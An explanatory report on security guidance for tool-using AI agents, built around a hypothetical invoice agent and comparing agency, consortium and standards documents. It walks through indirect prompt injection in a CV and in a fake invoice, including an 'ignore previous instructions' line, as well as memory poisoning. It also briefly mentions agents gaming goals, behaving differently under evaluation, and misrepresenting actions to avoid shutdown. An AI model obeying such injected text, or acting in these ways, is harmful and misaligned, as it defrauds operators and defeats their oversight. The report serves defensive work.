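# Security guidance for AI agents and tool-using systems since 2025

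## What an AI agent is and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by planning steps and acting through tools, often without a person approving each step. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as sending email, querying a database or running code. Organisations use agents to answer support tickets, install software updates and process paperwork, and agents need passwords and permissions to do this work. A fault can therefore cause an agent to move money or delete records. Since 2025, national cyber agencies, standards bodies and industry groups have published guidance on securing these systems. The guidance draws on both long-established computer security and newer research into how language models fail.

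Official definitions of an AI agent differ little. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public advice that January, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and some choice of action. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote in October with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, uses almost the same wording but with the term "SI agent". SI stands for super intelligence, the name US federal agencies have used in new documents for AI of any ability since an executive order of 29 September 2026.

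### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives a fuller list of an agent's parts. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) issued it on 1 May 2026 with five partner agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The label "the Five Eyes guidance" refers to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of these five countries. An agent is usually built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a great deal of text that produces its output by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The agent also has tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. The operator supplies instructions that set the agent's goal and the conditions under which it starts work.

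A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle 1,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent reads email and contracts, keeps a memory of suppliers, and exchanges messages with suppliers' own agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. It is allowed to release up to 60 payments an hour, each of up to €5,000.

The agent starts when an email arrives with an invoice attached. The scaffolding assembles a prompt, which is the text the model receives: the company's standing instructions, the email, the invoice and a list of the available tools. The model cannot open the contract database itself, so it outputs a short piece of text specifying a tool call, such as a search for the contract with that supplier. The scaffolding makes the call with credentials the company has issued, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The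 prompt now includes the agreed price, and the model may next request the purchase order or any records in memory of the supplier's bank account and past disputes. This cycle of output, tool call and result is the planning loop. It continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the scaffolding stops it. An ordinary invoice takes about 12 calls, the last of which release the payment and store a note for next time. The agent makes about 12,000 calls a month, far more than anyone in the accounts department will review.

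Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. Anthropic's documentation page *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port, one standard plug for many devices. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, included a sample request when it released a new version in July. The request is a few lines long and contains a method (call a tool), the name of the tool ("search"), the search term ("otters") and the name of the application making the call. A request with the same structure would move money if it named a payment tool and gave an amount and account number. Nothing in the sample shows which passage of the prompt led the model to make the request.

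A chatbot produces text for a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's output is an action carried out with real credentials. NIST limited its request to systems that can change "external state", meaning lasting changes outside the agent system itself, and excluded chatbots that do not act autonomously. The distinction has little to do with the model. A company could use the same model in a chat window and in the invoice agent, but a wrong bank account number would be an irritation in the chat window and a lost payment in the invoice agent. The person reading a chatbot's output serves as a last check on it, and an agent has no such check unless somebody builds one.

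### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The model receives the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and the email can contain sentences that look like instructions. Prompt injection is text placed where the model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model complies. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the candidate only writes text that the recruiter's system later reads and never uses the system directly.

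David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the piece in December 2025 for security staff who took prompt injection for an old problem, SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is command and which is data, so the database never runs the data. David C argues that an LLM cannot be fixed this way because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a sequence of tokens, with no built-in separation between commands and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data, and David C accepts that marking makes an attack harder. Filters that look for known phrases work less well, because an attacker can keep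 rewording the message. David C infers from how the models work that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and presents this as a likelihood.

David C would rather have engineers think of an older flaw, the confused deputy, in which a trusted program is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The Five Eyes guidance describes a scenario similar to the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts for convenience. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent then alters contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. The audit logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection.

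Programmers can fix a confused deputy in ordinary software by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should assume a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call. This assumption is pessimistic, since many injections fail, but it lets designers work out the damage an injection could do without knowing how often injections succeed.

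### Least privilege and blast radius

An attacker may gain the use of an agent's tools, so the choice of tools matters. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The rule is decades older than AI agents, and NIST, NSA and CISA restate it for agents' access to information, systems and tools. The Five Eyes agencies give two examples of agents that break it: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Organisations often grant such permissions at the design stage, when broad permissions are less work than narrow ones and nothing has gone wrong yet.

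Blast radius is the most damage that can follow if one component is compromised or misbehaves. For the invoice agent, part of this is the money it could send, which at sixty payments an hour of up to €5,000 each is €300,000 an hour. The high hourly limit undoes much of the protection that the limit on a single payment provides. Processing 1,000 invoices a month takes only about six payments per office hour, so the agent is allowed to pay ten times as fast as it needs to. Cutting the limit to ten payments an hour would reduce the possible loss to €50,000 an hour and hardly delay payments to suppliers.

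An agent's blast radius includes more than the money it can spend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants organisations to count the agent's credentials too. These include API keys, which are passwords that programs use with one another; OAuth grants, by which a user lets one program act in another on the user's behalf; and sessions that are already logged in. If the invoice agent reads email through a grant covering the whole finance department, it can reach everything in the department's mailboxes, whatever its payment limit.

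### Three sources of harm

The most obvious source is an outside attacker, who has no account on the system and places text, or a doctored tool, where the agent will encounter it. The CV and the procurement agent are both examples.

Authorised users can also cause harm by asking an agent to do something they aren't permitted to do themselves. In another scenario from the Five Eyes guidance, an organisation gives an agent wide write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the privileged IT group and could not have deleted the logs, but the agent deletes them because the system checks only the agent's permissions, not those of the person asking. This is also a confused deputy, although here the attacker is an insider who can ask the agent directly and doesn't need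 hidden text.

The remaining source is the agent itself, when it goes beyond its instructions without being prompted to. The Five Eyes agencies describe an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible, and which turns off security updates because they require reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose.

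NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it, so actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, as a footnote makes clear. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among the possible control incidents. If the invoice agent pays a stranger because it has found a quick way to empty its queue, that is a control incident, whereas the same payment made following instructions in an email is an attack. A good-faith request from an employee who asks the agent for too much fits neither category well, unless "operator" includes everyone who uses the system.

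The payments would look alike in the bank's records, but the remedies differ. Spending the whole budget on detecting malicious text gives a company no protection against the insider or the agent's own shortcuts. A limit on what the payment tool will do works against all of these threats, because it does not depend on why the model made the request.

### A malicious email reaches the invoice agent

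The fraud behind the attack predates AI agents. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* summarises advice from Australia's cyber agency, which describes how criminals break into or imitate the email account of a supplier or an executive, then redirect a payment or change the bank details on file. In 2026, some of these messages began trying to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found such phishing emails. Three months earlier, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

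The closest match to the invoice agent is a campaign that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on 22 October 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers, with instructions for email-reading agents hidden from human readers. Sightings like these show that criminals are trying the method, but they don't measure how often agents follow the instructions.

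An $88,000 bill would fail against the invoice agent because it is far above the €5,000 limit. An attacker who knew or guessed the limit would instead send a bill for €4,800 in the name of a real supplier, with invisible text saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The scaffolding copies the whole email, including the hidden text, into the prompt. If the model treats that text as part of its instructions, it requests a payment to the new account. The payment tool checks that the request comes from the invoice agent and that the amount is within the limit. The request passes both checks, so the system, working as designed, sends the money to an account chosen by the attacker.

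The attacker may receive more than one payment, because at the end of the task the model stores the supplier's details, including the new bank account. This is memory poisoning, which means planting false or malicious content in an agent's persistent memory (the information it stores in one session and reads in a later one). When the real supplier sends a genuine invoice the following month, the agent pays the attacker again, even though the email contains nothing suspicious. This may continue until the supplier asks about the missing money.

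The company could have stopped the attack at several points. For instance, if the payment tool accepted only accounts that a person had verified, the hidden text could not have triggered a payment to any other account. David C recommends a more general rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The rule came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, and Baibhav Bista. No company would let an unknown sender of email release its payments, so under this rule the invoice agent should have no access to the payment tool while it reads such a sender's email. This restriction conflicts with the agent's purpose, because the company bought it to read email from outsiders and pay them.

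## Which guidance exists and how binding it is

The company that runs the invoice agent has to decide whose advice to follow on conflicts like this one. Since February 2025, government agencies, industry consortia, protocol projects and formal standards bodies have published more than a dozen documents it could use. None of them binds a private company on its own, but a contract or a regulator can make some of them binding.

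### Agency advice

A national cyber agency can publish advice without a public vote or consultation, as soon as it and any partners agree on the text. Six agencies had to agree on the Five Eyes guidance, which CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced as a set of recommendations. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as the alliance's first guidance on agents, after more general guides to AI security in 2023 and 2024. The UK's NCSC also published a shorter summary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

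On 20 August 2026 the NCSC added interim advice in a blog post. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the post followed several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* also says the formal version is still being prepared. A company that relies on the post should therefore keep a dated copy.

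NIST, which is not a regulator, consults more widely than the cyber agencies do. On 12 January 2026, it asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including where existing security methods fall short and how to measure an agent's security (NIST, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). Comments closed on 9 March, and NIST planned to use them to inform voluntary guidelines.

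NIST published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* five weeks after the request. The initiative is a programme of work and contains no standard that a company could apply. NIST undertook to support industry-led standards, help develop open protocols and fund research into agent security and identity. According to the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026), NIST's voluntary guidelines will inform standards that industry writes. The work on identity began with a concept paper, open for comment until 2 April. On 27 October NIST was still developing the subject in blog posts, the second of which was Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

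In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on incidents. These are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, focused on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. NIST had also proposed security controls for agents in an August 2025 concept paper, announced in NIST (2025).

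### Consortium guidance

Consortia of companies, researchers and volunteers publish some of the shared guidance. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its list of the ten main security risks in web applications. Its volunteers published a guide to threats against agents in February 2025 and a Top 10 for agents on 9 December that year. Three of the project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, report in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had hundreds of contributors and received thousands of comments. Companies may follow, adapt or ignore the list.

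Other groups have published guidance on some of the same topics. In May 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an association of cloud providers, customers and security firms, issued a guide to testing agents by attacking them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, published design principles for secure agents in July. In October the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for logging in to one website with an account from another, published a white paper on agent identity. The paper describes problems and possible solutions but, unlike the login standard, does not set exact rules for software.

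### Protocol specifications

A protocol specification defines the messages that programs exchange. Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and Google created A2A in 2025. Both companies later placed their protocols under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Maintainers can revise these specifications quickly. MCP, for example, had three new versions in 2025 and another in July 2026.

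Developers follow a specification mostly because their systems won't work together otherwise. If the invoice agent sends a request in the wrong format, the contract database cannot answer it, so the developers have to fix the format. Security rules in the same specification are not enforced this way. A server that skips a required check on a user's permission may still connect and return correct data, so the flaw goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

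The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols, including OAuth, which the invoice agent uses to read email. Engineers have also sent it proposals for agents. Anyone may submit a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF approves a draft only after a working group and the wider organisation have reviewed it, so a vendor that advertises support for an Internet-Draft on agents may be supporting one engineer's proposal.

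### Formal standards

Formal standards bodies reach agreement through fixed procedures. ISO and IEC, the main international bodies, develop AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 1/SC 42, whose members are national standards organisations. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The International Telecommunication Union's standards arm, ITU-T, also works through its member states and issues "recommendations", which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

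The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, requires an organisation to have a process for managing its AI systems. An auditor can certify that process, but the certificate would not show whether the invoice agent can pay an unknown account. EN 304 223, from the European body ETSI, is more technical and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. This applies once the European Commission has accepted the standard as harmonised and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A company may use another method but must then show that it works. In 2023, the Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The request covered ten topics, including cybersecurity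 and human oversight, but agents were not a separate topic.

The Act's high-risk categories depend on what a system is for. Autonomy alone doesn't make a system high-risk, although Crowell & Moring write that the Act classes some systems, "including high-autonomy agents", as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that buys office furniture would not, even if nobody supervised it.

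The table lists the main documents by date.

| Date | Document | Publisher | Kind | Status and force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Agentic AI threat guide | OWASP | Consortium guidance | Published, revised December 2025; voluntary |
| May 2025 | Agentic AI red teaming guide | Cloud Security Alliance | Consortium guidance | Published; voluntary |
| July 2025 | Principles for secure agents | CoSAI | Consortium guidance | Published; voluntary |
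| 14 August 2025 | Concept paper on control overlays | NIST | Agency proposal | No controls to apply yet |
| October 2025 | White paper on agent identity | OpenID Foundation | Consortium guidance | Published; no requirements |
| 9 December 2025 | Top 10 for agents | OWASP | Consortium guidance | Published; voluntary |
| December 2025 | EN 304 223 | ETSI | Formal standard | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
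| 12 January 2026 | Request for information on agent security | NIST | Agency consultation | Closed 9 March 2026 |
| 17 February 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Agency programme | Plans for voluntary guidelines |
| 1 May 2026 | Five Eyes guidance | ASD's ACSC and five partners | Agency advice | Published; voluntary |
| July 2026 | New version of MCP | MCP project | Protocol specification | Software must match the format to connect |
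| 20 August 2026 | Interim advice on agents | UK NCSC | Agency advice | Voluntary; formal guidance will replace it |
| October 2026 | Key practices for incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Agency advice | Version 1.0; voluntary |
| 9 November 2026 | Taxonomy of attacks on AI | NIST | Agency draft | Comments until 18 December 2026 |

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Voluntary guidance becomes binding most directly through a contract. If the invoice company's contract with its bank or insurer requires it to follow the Five Eyes guidance, not following it is a breach. Regulators can have a similar effect without a new rule by asking during an inspection why a firm departed from well-known advice. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what supervisors expect and buyers demand, especially in finance.

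Government purchasing may turn advice on agents into requirements in the US. Crowell & Moring reports that the Department of Defense plans mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress told it to draw on existing cybersecurity documents as far as feasible. The firm expects these to include the Five Eyes guidance. It also describes a contract clause proposed for the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. The clause would require contractors to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, which is easier to audit than general advice to keep good records.

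Guidance may also matter after an incident. Crowell & Moring recommend using the published lists of threats before deployment, partly to create a "defensible record" that the organisation considered the risks. The invoice company could use this record to explain its choices to a court or an insurer. The record would not show that the controls worked, and a company could produce one without changing the agent's permissions.

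### The delay in NIST's overlays for agents

NIST's control overlays could give companies more precise guidance than general advice. NIST maintains a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt by choice. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with supplementary guidance, adapted from a standard baseline. NIST states in its FAQ that the overlays are optional.

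For example, the catalogue's control AC-6 requires least privilege in any computer system. An overlay for agents could explain how to apply it to an agent's tools, and the invoice company could then compare its payment permissions with that text. The concept paper of 14 August 2025 proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes these agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision, as the invoice agent does.

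NIST planned to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as software that ranks job applicants. The outline (NIST, 2026) contains a partial list of controls and a proposed format for each entry. Under its sample text for AC-6, an organisation should give users, services and models only the access they need, so that the model is available only to authorised people. The invoice company is instead worried about what the model itself can access.

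The outline also changed the timetable. NIST now planned an introductory volume followed by four volumes of overlays, the last combining single agents and groups of agents. Drafts of the first two volumes were due by the third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. The whole series was to be final in 2027, "pending available resources".

When NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, both agent overlays were still "proposed". The page offered only the concept paper and the predictive outline. It listed no draft overlay of any kind, fourteen months after the concept paper and almost four months after the June deadline. OWASP went from its first threat guide to a finished Top 10 in ten months, though its list of risks did not have to fit a large existing catalogue, as an overlay does. A company already using an agent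 can consult the OWASP Top 10, but not yet a NIST overlay for agents.

If NIST keeps to its plan, the final agent volume will appear 16 to 28 months after the concept paper. The agent volume comes last, and NIST missed its deadline for the first volumes, which makes the later end of that range more likely.

### The change from "AI" to "SI"

The October update also renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" because of the September executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order applies the new term to whatever US law already defines as AI. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

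The change in terminology does not apply to existing rules, contracts and grants, and NIST has not altered its earlier publications, so readers need to search for both terms. The overlay project is called COSAiS in documents from before the change and COSIS in later ones. NIST's AI centre was renamed from CAISI to CAISSI.

The new abbreviation also has an older, unrelated meaning. In NIST's catalogue, "SI" is the code for controls on system and information integrity. SI-10, for example, covers checking the information that enters a system, and it applies to ordinary software as well as to AI. An overlay for SI systems will contain many controls whose numbers begin with SI in the older sense.

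### Why formal work takes longer

The simplest explanation for the slow pace of formal standards is that they require consensus. National members may object to a definition, a test or a cost that falls on their own industries, and the committee must address those objections before publishing. This process gives the standard wide acceptance, but at ISO's usual pace, a committee that started work on agents today would publish near the end of 2029.

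NIST decides for itself what to publish, so international voting cannot explain the delay in its overlays. In its plan, NIST points to limited resources and to work on one volume after another. The method also matters, because the overlays build on NIST's taxonomy of attacks. NIST says the team matches those attacks with controls, notes which controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the controls to each use case. The 2025 taxonomy already covered some attacks on agents, but a separate index of them first appeared in the draft of November 2026. If NIST uses the same method for the agent volume, an important input is still open for comment.

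That draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), has five authors, from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-software company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. Its stated purpose includes "establishing a common language" for other standards and practice guides, but agreement on terms is still incomplete. ISO's 2022 vocabulary defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals, which is broad enough that it arguably covers a thermostat. US descriptions also vary. NIST, NSA and CISA say an agent system "typically" includes a generative model with tools, whereas NIST's description for the overlays lists abilities such as reasoning and planning and doesn't mention a generative model.

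MCP also went through two new versions between the concept paper of August 2025 and the project's renaming. A standard that prescribed the details of one version could be out of date on publication. Leaving those details out would make it last longer, but the invoice company would then have to work out for itself what "adequate authorisation" means for a payment tool. Formal bodies often choose general wording so that their standards last, and someone else then writes the detailed instructions.

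### Consortium guidance as a substitute

Companies are deploying agents without waiting for that process. Crowell & Moring cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years, while only 13% of organisations think they have adequate governance for theirs. The forecast may be far too high, but even a company with one agent that can make payments needs guidance.

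Consortium guidance can be published quickly, and many of its writers build or attack agents for a living. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced the Top 10, they named a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries. These examples are evidence that the six problems are not just theoretical, but they do not show how common the problems are.

According to Crowell & Moring, the Five Eyes government agencies also refer readers to OWASP's Top 10 and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI maintained by the non-profit MITRE. The OWASP list was then less than five months old. Some people work on both government and OWASP guidance. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, for example, reviewed the Top 10 and co-wrote the November taxonomy. This overlap helps the documents agree, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached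 the same conclusions.

The most obvious objection to this arrangement is commercial interest. OWASP's review board included employees of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Cisco, and the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security software for agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also invited sponsors to join the project. None of this shows that a vendor distorted the list, and the board also had members from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Commercial influence is more likely to affect what a document leaves out. The ASD's ACSC guidance, for example, tells organisations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent. A company that sells agents or security products for them has little reason to suggest this.

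Overlap between guides causes more everyday trouble. OWASP has published a threat guide, a threat modelling guide, advice for developers, the Top 10, and shorter papers on MCP and identity. Memory poisoning is T1 in the threat guide and part of ASI06 in the Top 10, while NIST's taxonomy uses its own numbering. A security team that follows all of these documents can spend days matching labels that lead to the same control. OWASP revised the threat guide in December 2025 to align it with the Top 10, which reduces the problem among its own documents.

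The lack of a conformity test is harder to fix. Such a test has a fixed procedure and a defined result, so two competent assessors examining the same system should agree on whether it passes. A list of ten risks with suggested remedies doesn't provide this. A company could claim to follow the Top 10 after discussing each entry in a meeting or after trying each attack on its agent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services refer to OWASP's work on agents, and that GoDaddy put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into production. This shows that the work has influence among large companies, but not whether their agents suffer fewer successful attacks.

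On balance, consortium guidance is a good substitute for a standard when a company is looking for threats it has missed, but not when it has to prove something to an outsider.

### Choosing documents for the invoice agent

The invoice company could reasonably start with the Five Eyes guidance, which covers the whole life of an agent and comes from agencies with no product to sell. It can use OWASP's Top 10 to check for threats it has missed. For the connections to its contract database and its suppliers' agents, it needs the MCP and A2A specifications in the versions it runs. It can also use NIST's existing catalogue without waiting for the overlay, since AC-6 already requires least privilege and the company can work out what that means for a payment tool.

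A supplier's promise to "follow industry guidance" gives the company very little protection. The contract should name each document with its version and date, and turn the important advice into testable conditions. For example, it could require the payment tool to refuse any bank account that an employee has not verified. The company can test this in an afternoon by sending the agent an invoice with a new account number.

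## What security rules written for AI models miss when the model can act

An action-centric requirement applies to what the system may do, such as its permissions, credentials or approvals. One example is a contract term that makes a payment tool refuse unverified bank accounts. A model-centric requirement, such as checking training data for tampering or scanning emails for hidden instructions, applies to the model, its training data, or its inputs and outputs.

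The invoice company could write "never pay an unverified account" in the agent's standing instructions, or it could program the payment tool to reject such accounts. The written rule is one more input to the model, and it works only if the model follows it. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services and the security training organisation SANS regard such instructions as suggestions and recommend default-deny, under which a system refuses any action not explicitly allowed.

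A company that already follows an AI security standard has probably met many requirements that focus on the model. It can find the gaps by asking how each requirement affects the agent's actions.

### ETSI's baseline and the UK code behind it

EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), contains 13 principles, divided into 72 numbered provisions. The principles follow the five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Most provisions assign a duty to developers, who create or adapt the system, or to system operators, who run it. The invoice company is an operator, and also a developer if it built its own scaffolding. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations.

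Much of the ETSI standard comes from the UK government's voluntary code of practice of January 2025, which has the same 13 principles. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard builds on that code and on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA. ETSI's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". ETSI first published the text as a technical specification in April 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gives the same totals of 13 and 72 for that version. ETSI therefore probably changed little of substance between then and December, while OWASP's volunteers were writing a separate list for agents.

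The standard takes its vocabulary from machine learning. ETSI defines 19 terms, including "training data" and "model inversion" (working out private facts about the training data from a model's outputs), but not "agent" or "tool". Under its definition, an AI system generates "outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions". Actions appear only in a note, as something that can follow a prediction.

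One of the 72 provisions, 5.1.2-6, deals directly with permissions on connected systems and makes least privilege mandatory. Developers and operators must grant an AI system only the permissions its function requires on those systems, and must assess the risks of granting them. A strict assessor could use the provision to challenge the invoice agent's limit of 60 payments an hour, since six are enough. But it would not clearly stop the €4,800 fraud, because paying suppliers is the agent's function and the provision does not restrict which accounts may receive money. Another provision lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when choosing controls, so the company could record the danger of a changed account number and accept it.

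ETSI's one example of a rate limit restricts how often outsiders can query a model, which makes the model harder to copy or poison. The invoice company also needs a limit on the model's own actions, to protect its bank account.

### The 13 principles applied to the invoice agent

In the table below, "sufficient" means the company could apply the principle as written. "Partial" means the principle helps but leaves open an important decision about the agent's actions, and "silent" means it does not address those actions.

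| Principle | Rating | Effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | Sufficient | Training must fit each role, so accounts staff can learn about hidden text in invoices |
| 2. Design for security | Partial | The agent gets only the permissions it needs, with no rule on whom it may pay |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Partial | Threat modelling is mandatory, but the three attacks given as examples target models and training data |
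| 4. Enable human responsibility | Partial | The design should allow human oversight, with no rule on which payments need approval |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Partial | The inventory includes connections between assets but does not mention an agent's memory |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Partial | Access controls cover APIs, models and data, but there is no limit on outgoing actions |
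| 7. Secure the supply chain | Partial | The company must vet components, with no rule for tools that an agent loads while running |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Silent | Developers should log changes to prompts, but a higher payment limit needs no entry |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Partial | Security tests come before deployment, with no mention of testing tool use |
| 10. Communicate with users | Sufficient | Staff receive guidance on the system's limits and should get support after an incident |
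| 11. Maintain updates | Partial | A major update should lead to new tests, but a new tool may not count as one |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Partial | The operator must log actions and should analyse the logs, but nothing holds back a payment |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | Silent | The company deletes data and settings, with no duty to cancel credentials in other systems |

Two of the principles cover agents sufficiently, nine cover them partly and two do not cover them. The gap in principle 13 is easy to overlook. If the company retires the agent and deletes the model and its settings, the OAuth grant for the finance department's mailboxes may remain valid at the email provider. Anyone with a copy of the token could then keep reading the department's mail.

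A more lenient reader could raise several of the partial ratings, because another provision requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. Read broadly, that provision covers a malicious invoice, but it would not help an engineer decide whether to filter the email, verify the account or ask a person. The lack of detail is partly deliberate, because ETSI intended a high-level baseline for every kind of AI system and put implementation examples in a separate technical report.

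### The five risk categories in the Five Eyes guidance

ASD's ACSC and its partners organise their guidance around what can go wrong with an agent. Their first category, privilege risks, covers agents with too much access and attackers who steal or imitate an agent's identity. Their example is the procurement agent that approved an attacker's payments.

Design and configuration risks arise from how an organisation sets up the system. In the agencies' scenario, a customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on its old authorisation decisions. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The invoice agent would have a similar fault if it loaded the list of approved suppliers each morning and kept paying a supplier the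 company had removed at noon.

Behaviour risks are closest to the older work on AI security. They include prompt injection, poisoned training data, and agents that find harmful shortcuts or behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies also include deception in this category, such as an agent misrepresenting its actions to avoid being shut down.

The remaining categories are structural and accountability risks. Structural failures come from the connections between components. The agencies describe a group of agents in which a small coordination flaw causes repeated replanning until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, others accept them as true, and one selects a malicious tool that spreads the damage. Accountability failures make the cause of an error hard to find. If separate agents plan, look up and execute a payment, and each keeps its own incomplete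 log, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused an error.

The categories overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as a way to classify incidents. In the €4,800 fraud, hidden text changed the model's behaviour, the payment tool's configuration accepted any account, and the agent had direct access to payments while reading a stranger's email.

### What the recommended practices govern

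After the risks, the agencies recommend 22 groups of practices: four for design, seven for development, six for deployment and five for operation. Sorting the groups by what they mainly govern shows roughly how far the guidance has shifted its focus away from the model.

| Object | Groups | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | Comprehensive testing; appropriate evaluation | Red teaming; output validation; performance monitoring |
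| Input | 2 | Controlled context; input management | None |
| Identity | 2 | Identity management; privileges and authentication | None |
| Tool | 1 | Third-party components | None |
| Action | 10 | Oversight mechanisms; resilience; progressive deployment; secure defaults; guardrails and constraints; isolation; human in the loop | Defence in depth; threat modelling; governance |
| Record | 2 | Accountability; monitoring and auditing | None |

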